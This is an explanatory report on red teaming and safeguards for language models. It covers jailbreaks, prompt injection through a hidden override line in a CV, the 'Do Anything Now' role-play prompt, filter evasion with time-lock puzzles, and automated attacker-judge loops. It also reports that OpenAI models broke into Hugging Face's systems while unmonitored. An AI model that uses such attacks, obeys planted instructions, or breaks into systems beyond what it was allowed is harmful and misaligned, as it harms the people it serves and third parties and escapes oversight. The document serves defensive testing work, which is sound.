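# Adversarial testing and the safeguards of language models: from safety frameworks to the response to published jailbreaks

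## Safeguards, jailbreaks and adversarial testing: the basics

Adversarial testing of a language model means deliberately trying to make its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix them before someone malicious finds the same faults. Safeguards are anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, including refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring and limits on access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do adversarial testing because they have committed in published documents, and in some places are required by law, to keep people from misusing their models for purposes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

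### Why a model can give harmful help

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers collect much of that writing from the public web, so it includes chemistry lectures and security manuals. People can use the resulting skills for good or harm. A model that can find a software flaw for an engineer to fix can find the same flaw for an attacker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it does not block all security work because defenders need the same help.

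Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps partly, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this may damage a model's ability to generalise and to recognise harmful content. Other methods try to make a trained model unlearn what it knows, but researchers have extracted the supposedly unlearned material. So developers leave much of the knowledge in place and train the model to withhold it.

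### Why the boundary is never exact

In outline, a developer teaches a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then adjusting the model until its own replies look like these examples. The finished model has a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden requests. This tendency is strong for requests close to the training examples and less dependable for those further away. Models also pick their words partly at random, so their responses to the same request can vary. Kumari, in *Explained*, a primer for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, points out that a prompt which fails once may work when someone changes or repeats it.

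*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that machine learning approximates a boundary from training data, and that better data improve the approximation but no model generalises perfectly. NIST describes two ways in which the approximation fails. First, safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training does, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Second, the model has also been trained to follow instructions, and a request that relies heavily on this training can bring it into conflict with the safety training.

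*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. A model with an exact refusal boundary would treat a harmful request the same way under every disguise that leaves its intent unchanged, but training can include only some disguises. The experiment used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version, and trained the model to refuse the disguised version as it refused the plain one. The test set contained 100 new requests in the same format, so even a perfect score would not show that the model would resist other kinds of disguise that an attacker might use.

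People also disagree about where the boundary should be. *ClearHarm*, a set of test questions, was built partly because many questions in earlier sets were only ambiguously harmful, and some developers' own rules permit answering them. Anthropic faces the same problem with requests for help with penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and the wording seldom proves either.

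*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no fast filter placed in front of the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter is assumed to run faster than the model, because a filter as powerful as the model would need a guard of its own. It also has no access to the model's internals and must let nearly all innocent prompts through. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and hide a message until somebody has spent a set amount of computation on it. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but the filter doesn't have time even to tell that an instruction is there. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

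Ball and colleagues concede that that model is contrived, so the theorem does not show that any deployed model has the weakness. They reply that flaws which looked artificial on paper have often become real exploits. This is a fair warning, but it gives no estimate of how large the gap is in practice. The theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's internal workings, as some newer safeguards do.

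Models vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. For some kinds of malicious request, though, it measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who works at the Institute, gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, presumably for the same pair. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports running identical attacks on four leading models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. This is compatible with the Institute's finding vulnerabilities in every system, since a model can withstand a fixed set of attacks and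 still be jailbroken by experts who have hours to adapt theirs.

### The main terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant that knows every detective novel in stock and must not reveal the endings.

The shop's safeguards start with training the assistant to decline when a customer asks who the culprit is. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as these refusals, stop a user who already has access from drawing out harmful behaviour. Access safeguards, such as a ban on customers who repeatedly try to get the assistant to name culprits, keep certain people from using the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as a monthly check that the assistant still refuses, keep the other measures working over time. Developers generally use several layers of safeguards so that one will catch what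 another misses.

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing its answer) and flags the harmful ones. The shop's classifier reads each draft reply and blocks any that name a murderer. If it blocks the reply to a schoolboy who asks who stabbed Julius Caesar, that is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. If the shop deliberately blocks all questions about stabbings so that it reveals fewer real endings, the harmless questions it blocks as a result are its safety margin.

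A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give an answer that its safeguards are meant to block. It is universal if the same technique works for most of the requests the safeguards cover, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. Sources set the bar for "universal" in different places. CNAS uses the word when the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, and gives the example of a prompt that unlocked cyber, weapons and sexual topics. NIST requires only that an attack work on a range of separate queries. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* requires that it work "consistently" on a wide variety of harmful queries. A technique that unlocked every cyber request but no chemistry requests would count as universal for some readers and limited for others, so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak, or to have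 found none, means little without a definition.

The shop may pay ten keen readers to spend a week trying to get the assistant to reveal endings and writing down what worked. This is adversarial testing, or red teaming. NIST defines red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Models can do part of this work, with one writing attacks and another judging the answers.

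A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes what those members have begun to agree on for cyber risk. They set capability thresholds, evaluate whether a model has reached them, and take measures to reduce the risk, while weighing how much the same capabilities help defenders. The bookshop's framework would require that, once the assistant can work out an ending from the opening chapters alone, the classifier is running before customers get access and the manager signs off.

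### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards. In prompt injection, at least in the form that matters most here, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, and the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview.

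This works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in its design marks the instructions as orders and the CV as material to read. Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, which programmers fixed by making the database handle instructions and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. He recommends limiting what the system can do if the trick succeeds, such as by denying it powerful tools while it reads text from strangers.

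The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, and people confuse them often enough that the programmer Willison (2024) wrote a post to complain about it. NIST calls an attack "direct" prompt injection when the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions, and a jailbreak may work this way. Planted text can also carry a jailbreak. For someone choosing a defence, the useful question is whose interests the attack harms. Banning malicious accounts makes sense against a user who jailbreaks a model, but it doesn't protect the recruiter, whose own account is in good order.

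### Testing safeguards and testing capability

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such an assessment as structured tests in one domain, based on a study of who might do harm and how, and followed by analysis. Evaluators want the safeguards off because a model that refuses every question scores zero, even if it could answer them. A safeguard test keeps the safeguards on and measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the model.

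Neither result can be inferred from the other. The bookshop's assistant may be easy to trick yet harmless because it has no information about the novels' endings, or it may have all the endings and reliably withhold them. Capability benchmarks also predict resistance to jailbreaks poorly. Davies reports an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards.

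It also matters whether a test of safeguards includes attacks, because a model can refuse harmful requests made in plain words and still comply when they are disguised. Many benchmarks use plain requests and count the refusals. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, calls this baseline safety and distinguishes it from resistance to users who are actively trying to get around the guardrails.

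### From war games to export controls

Red teaming is decades older than language models. In Cold War exercises, a "red" team played the Soviet side so that American planners could find weaknesses in their plans. The computer security industry later adopted the term for hired attacks on a client's networks. AI developers widened the meaning when they adopted it. NIST's definition covers unforeseen undesirable behaviour as well as break-ins by an adversary.

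Jailbreaks began among ordinary users. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people shared a prompt called "Do Anything Now", which told the model to play a character without restrictions. CNAS describes it as working on almost any forbidden question. Developers responded with better training, classifiers, and payments to outsiders who reported flaws. Governments also became involved early. The AI Security Institute began running evaluations in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists safeguards among the subjects of two years of government-led testing.

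The advantage has since shifted between defenders and attackers. According to CNAS, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack in January 2026 without a universal jailbreak, although attackers found narrower ones. A month later the Institute published an automated attack that works without access to a model's internals, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In June a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and the company took the model offline.

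### The cycle of work

Developers test and improve safeguards in a repeating cycle. A developer specifies what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, has people and programs attack them, and measures how often and how easily the attacks succeed. It then builds protections against the weaknesses found and tunes them, because every tightening also blocks some harmless users. Someone has to decide whether the evidence supports release. The AI Security Institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards cover much of this process: stating the requirements, planning the safeguards, documenting the evidence, planning regular reassessment, and judging whether the evidence and plan suffice. After release, outsiders continue to attack the safeguards and report jailbreaks to the developer, which rates how serious each one is and fixes those that need it. Testers then have to attack the safeguards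 again, because a fix changes what they block, sometimes in unintended ways.

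## Stating what the safeguards must prevent

A promise only to "prevent misuse" can't be tested, because it doesn't say what would break it. To turn it into a requirement, the developer has to name the harm, the people who might cause it, the resources those people have, the help the model must not give them, and the level of protection promised. In security engineering, a threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what resources.

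The bookshop might promise that its assistant won't spoil the novels. It could turn this promise into a requirement that a customer with an ordinary account, no technical skill and one free evening must not be able to get the assistant to name the culprit in more than one of the fifty bestsellers. If a tester who keeps to those conditions gets two names, the shop has failed to meet the requirement. The assistant could meet it and still fail against a customer with a free month, or reveal every ending outside the top fifty.

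AI developers' safety frameworks are usually clear about the harm to be prevented and who might cause it. They are much vaguer about how long an attacker may spend on jailbreaking and how often the safeguards may fail, so testers have to get those figures from the developer or choose their own.

### Thresholds and safeguards in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, but they set different thresholds and make different commitments for models that cross them.

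Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

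At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to use classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which filter requests and answers about such weapons. Testers can check this by running the same attacks on the old and new classifiers. Anthropic also plans to use access controls, red teaming and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. For the higher threshold, it recommends safeguards that would make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Testers can't tell whether safeguards meet that standard until someone decides how many successes count as "reliably". Anthropic's goal for its internal red team is more definite. By the time models can automate AI research, it wants the team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

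Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is less binding than it used to be. Under an earlier version, the company could deploy a model past a threshold only after it had put the required safeguards in place. The rewritten policy that Anthropic (2026) announced in February separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

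OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is High in cyber if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical in cyber if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

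OpenAI connects these levels to adversarial testing in more detail than Anthropic does. Its staff list the ways a severe harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and then set a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. If OpenAI claims that users can't jailbreak the model, expert red teamers can record how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. If it relies on monitoring to catch abusers, testers can measure how much abuse the monitors miss and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. If it relies on admitting only trustworthy users, red teamers can count the accounts they can open undetected. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it calls flawed.

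OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how well safeguards must perform to pass. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework clearer than the previous version but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't give a level of assurance. The complaint is fair, since OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two honest evaluators could read the same red-team results and disagree about whether OpenAI had done so.

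The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, staff develop safeguards, test how robust they are and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only if its governance body finds the case adequate. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the framework describes the attackers as having low to medium resources, but it doesn't specify a corresponding budget or number of hours for a red team.

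The three companies also cover different harms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table has none, even though cyber safeguards were central to the dispute over its Fable 5 model. Someone testing those safeguards has to look for the requirement in the categories of use that Anthropic published for its classifiers.

### OpenAI's announced rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two events that had shown growing risks. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September, the first time a model had received it from the company.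 On 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 text still stands. This is awkward because OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models became Critical. Under the entry for Critical models, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did announce stronger safeguards for Astra, and it may well have specified them internally in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes the company's general approach, which covers sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protections against misuse after release. But outsiders still have no published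 general standard for judging a Critical model's safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% extra computing. A tester can stage such activity and time the alert. The monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Any framework that switches on safeguards at a threshold has this weakness, because a developer who underestimates a model may leave it without the safeguards that testers need to examine.

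### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

To judge whether a particular answer is a failure, a tester needs rules about individual requests, because a threshold only establishes when a developer needs safeguards. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service, it published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers are meant to distinguish. The last column of this table follows from Anthropic's descriptions.

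| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do | What a tester counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging a power supply | Block every request | The user gets the help |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | The user gets the help, even after claiming to have permission |
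| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | No single response; only a rate could fail |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow | The classifier blocks the request |

To use the categories, a tester writes requests for each one, disguises the harmful ones, and records which get through. The tester also has to decide whether to test the classifiers or the whole system. Anthropic also trains the model itself to behave safely, so if a classifier misses a request for ransomware but the model refuses it, only the classifier has failed. Some apparent jailbreaks don't count. Anthropic leaves fraud without a cyber element and cheating in games outside the scope of these classifiers, and it doesn't try to stop users from extracting the model's system prompt,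 because it publishes it.

Pass and fail are easiest to define at the two ends of the risk range. The safeguards should always block requests for ransomware and allow requests to fix a known bug. Blocking a bug fix is less serious than allowing ransomware, and a tester should report the two kinds of error separately. In the low-risk category, Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests as part of its safety margin, but it hasn't published a target rate. A tester can therefore measure how many of these requests the classifiers block, but can't say whether the number is too high.

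The limit on vulnerability searches is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can find, and to withhold flaws that only Fable 5 or a top expert would find. The right answer to a request therefore depends on what competing models can currently do. A tester first has to decide which models count as "widely available" and run the same task on them. If a rival releases a better model, a high-risk search may become low-risk even though Fable 5 has not changed. The wording of a request may not help either, because "Check this code for security problems" looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years.

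Security professionals can also reasonably object to parts of the prohibited list. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection and moving data out of a network, but prohibits them because they could do great harm and often occur in real attacks. A request can also fit both a benign and a prohibited category. Reverse engineering malware is benign and modifying it is prohibited, but an analyst may need to modify a sample to run it in a safe environment. Two testers could label that request differently and get different failure rates from identical answers. They should agree on the label before the test, or at least report disputed requests separately.

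The wording of a request seldom proves that the user has permission to run a penetration test, so OpenAI checks the customer instead. It offers GPT-6 Cyber for authorised penetration testing and exploit development through a special access tier. An answer that would be a failure for Fable 5 can be the intended answer in that tier.

### Harms below the catastrophic thresholds

Safety frameworks leave out most of the harm that an ordinary chat assistant can do. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An assistant that encouraged a suicidal teenager, or marked down job applicants with foreign names, would fall far below that threshold. Developers handle such problems through other policies, and companies that build products on their models must handle them too.

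The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is a common starting point for this broader work. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation following it decides who is responsible, works out who could be harmed in the setting where it uses the system, measures the risks, and acts on the most important ones. A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks, including help with weapons but also bias, breaches of privacy, confident false statements, and content that recommends self-harm.

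NIST doesn't set thresholds, so each organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept and write its own requirements. The threat models can differ considerably from those for weapons. With self-harm, the person asking is usually the one in danger, and may not intend to attack anything. Testers need realistic conversations in which a user's distress emerges slowly, as well as deliberate jailbreaks. With bias, a single answer often proves little. A tester can submit pairs of job applications identical except for the name and compare the scores, but the organisation then has to specify in the requirement how large a difference it will tolerate.

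### What the law requires

European Union law requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

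The Act doesn't explain what a good adversarial test consists of. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must write a safety and security framework and ensure that their safeguards can withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires published frameworks but doesn't prescribe a particular test. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds, mitigations and use of outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1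 million for a violation, including failure to follow the company's own framework.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315. Several of these laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The two documents define the worst harms differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in losses would meet that definition but fall far below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. Testers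 who worked only from the Preparedness Framework could therefore miss scenarios that the law covers.

### Companies that write their own thresholds

Even under these laws, companies mostly write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through usage rules and investigations. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check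 whether it followed its procedures and don't judge the outcomes.

The best argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they know their models better than anyone else, and that outsiders can hold them to a threshold once it is published. A threshold fixed in a statute could also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often. Legislators can still correct a company's omissions. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI accordingly included the subject in its governance framework a year after dropping it from its own safety framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not yet set tiers for it, so there is still no requirement that a tester could show the company had failed to meet.

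This reply works better against broken promises than weak ones, because California can penalise a company that ignores its own framework, but a company that promised very little could comply easily. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same direction. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, they proposed shared capability thresholds and wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing one, but left open who would enforce this. They also proposed to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the figures OpenAI published for its own models come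 from internal code that outsiders can't check.

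## Planning and running the adversarial test

Once a developer has stated what its safeguards must prevent, someone must decide what to attack, who will attack it, what the attackers may know, how long they get, and what counts as success. These choices can change the result as much as the safeguards do, so a developer that says only that it "red-teamed" a model tells outsiders very little. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry practice, warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and drew up a bank of questions for planning tests.

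### What to attack

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, the product and the system. The model is the trained network alone. The product is the application people use, with its filters and tools. The system also includes the monitoring, staff and users around the product. A tester could attack the bookshop's model with no filter, the chat assistant as customers use it, or the whole system, including the employee who bans customers for repeatedly asking about culprits.

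Testing only the finished product can miss a weak safeguard because a stronger one makes up for it. Suppose the bookshop's testers write 100 disguised requests for endings. The refusal training stops 80, and the reply filter, tested alone, also stops 80. If both miss the same 20, all 20 get through and the filter has added nothing, but if their misses are unrelated, only about four do. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together.

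Testing only the model, by contrast, can miss flaws in the rest of the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. In one, the team tested a video-processing application and found a flaw that prompting the model alone would not have exposed: an outdated software component that might let an attacker reach internal resources.

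Microsoft's testers choose their targets by starting from a harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They consider what the model can do, since hiding instructions in an encoding achieves little if the model is too small to read it. They also consider how people will use the model, because the same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

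### What the attackers know and how long they have

Most attackers can only send requests to a model and read its answers, which is called black-box access. White-box access lets them inspect or alter the model's internals. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic black-box test should limit the number of requests, because a company can ban a user who sends thousands of obviously hostile ones. If the developer plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), testers should be allowed to retrain the model, since retraining usually breaks the safeguards. A developer may give testers of a closed model more access than criminals would have, to find weaknesses sooner.

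Outside testers rarely get this much access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that most have tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

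The threat model should determine how much time testers get, but there is no obvious way to convert an expert's hours into a novice's. Novices can also copy jailbreaks that experts have posted online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on forums. A test in which novices must devise every jailbreak themselves may therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

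A fixed testing period is easier to plan and pay for, but it can end just as the testers find something interesting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them, planned to investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI for two days but needed six, according to Charnock and colleagues. An open-ended test avoids this problem, but without a stopping rule, such as finishing a list of planned attacks, it could continue long after it stops producing useful results.

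### What counts as a find

Testers should define a successful attack before they start. For example, they should decide whether the bookshop's assistant has revealed the ending if it confidently names the butler when the murderer was the doctor. A model can likewise agree to help with a weapon but give instructions that don't work, or that any textbook contains. Searching the reply for suspicious words won't show whether such attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues prefer a rubric, a written scale that a judge uses to grade how harmful the reply is.

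*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators record a plan before testing, including the system version, the methods and the evidence they need to reach a conclusion. They should explain any later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. "Insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. In-house teams would benefit from the same rules, because people under pressure to launch a product may be tempted to reclassify a successful attack as out of scope.

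The plan also has to specify how testers will count attempts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a team that stops after one brilliant, successful attempt and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team had also made 99 useless attempts, the rate would have been 1%, although the model would have been just as vulnerable.

### Choosing the attackers

Each kind of attacker has characteristic strengths and blind spots.

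| Attackers | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Faults that depend on knowing how the product works | Faults in assumptions they share with the builders | Permanent staff, and outsiders' doubts about the result |
| Subject experts | Whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon or break into a network | Unusual ways of prompting, unless they work with someone who knows jailbreaks | Scarce people's time |
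| Paid crowds | Surprising approaches from many different people | Technical errors in answers, and anything too sensitive to show the public | Prizes, and sorting through duplicates |
| Automated attackers | Variations on known methods, and how often each works | New kinds of harm, and faults the automatic judge can't recognise | Computing, and people to check the judge |
| Government institutes | Threats that require national-security knowledge | Weaknesses in internal systems that developers won't open | Public money, and negotiations over access |

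Microsoft combines several of these. Its red team once tested by hand, but the number of products made that impractical, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the replies. People still choose the targets and invent new kinds of attack. The team brings in specialists when neither its own members nor a model can judge an answer, as in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. It also found that simple manual techniques often worked at least as well as attacks that use a model's internals to compute an effective prompt. This is useful experience from many products, but Microsoft's staff are describing their own work and don't compare different kinds of tester on the same product.

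Language is another reason to use a varied team. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after giving them safety training only in English. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The testers don't assume that this would hold for languages with much less training text, or that people in every culture would consider the same things harmful.

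Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, a website where members of the public compete for prizes by getting AI systems to break their rules. In a 2025 contest, by the organisers' count, entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. No in-house team could make that many attempts by hand. But the number of distinct weaknesses they found can't be worked out from the total, because one good trick can produce thousands of successes. Prize rules also affect what entrants look for. If every success earns the same prize, few entrants will spend a week on one difficult target.

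Government institutes exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the network's first joint guidance and is meant partly for private evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists developers' reasons for inviting outsiders: to confirm the company's claims, make the methods more independent, and add expertise the company lacks.

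When the budget is limited, it probably makes sense to run automated attacks first and fix the known faults they expose, so that experts don't spend expensive hours rediscovering them. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, since a repair may create a new weakness.

### How automated testing works

An automated attacker is a program that repeatedly tries a message, scores the reply and revises the message. To test the bookshop's assistant, a tester gives the program a goal, such as obtaining the name of the culprit in a particular novel. An attacking model writes a message, and the program sends it to the assistant. A second model, the judge, scores the reply, perhaps 1 for a flat refusal, 5 for a strong hint and 10 for the correct name. The attacking model is then given its message, the reply and the score, and writes another attempt. The loop ends when the score is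 high enough or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

The program can use the score to improve its attempts without an explanation of why any of them worked. If one message gets a hint, the program can try twenty variations on it and continue with whichever gets closest. It can also repeat a successful message many times to measure how reliably the jailbreak works.

The judge is the weak point. If it hasn't been given the ending and gives 10 to any reply that names a character, the program will get better at making the assistant guess, and will report successes in which the reply didn't reveal the ending. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges adequate for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. A person who knows the subject should therefore check the apparent successes. They should also check a sample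 of the failures, because a judge that misses harmful answers makes the safeguards look better than they are.

Such a program is also a ready-made attack tool. PyRIT can use powerful models that lack safeguards to write attacks, so a developer should protect its own version, and its collection of successful prompts, as carefully as other security secrets.

### Scale AI's argument for testing products

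Wang and colleagues at Scale AI think much academic red teaming pursues the wrong problems. Researchers often test models against general ideas of harm, although no single definition suits every product. A tool for novelists may need to write a violent scene that a maths tutor for children should refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore want red teams to start from a product's own safety specification and try to make the product violate it.

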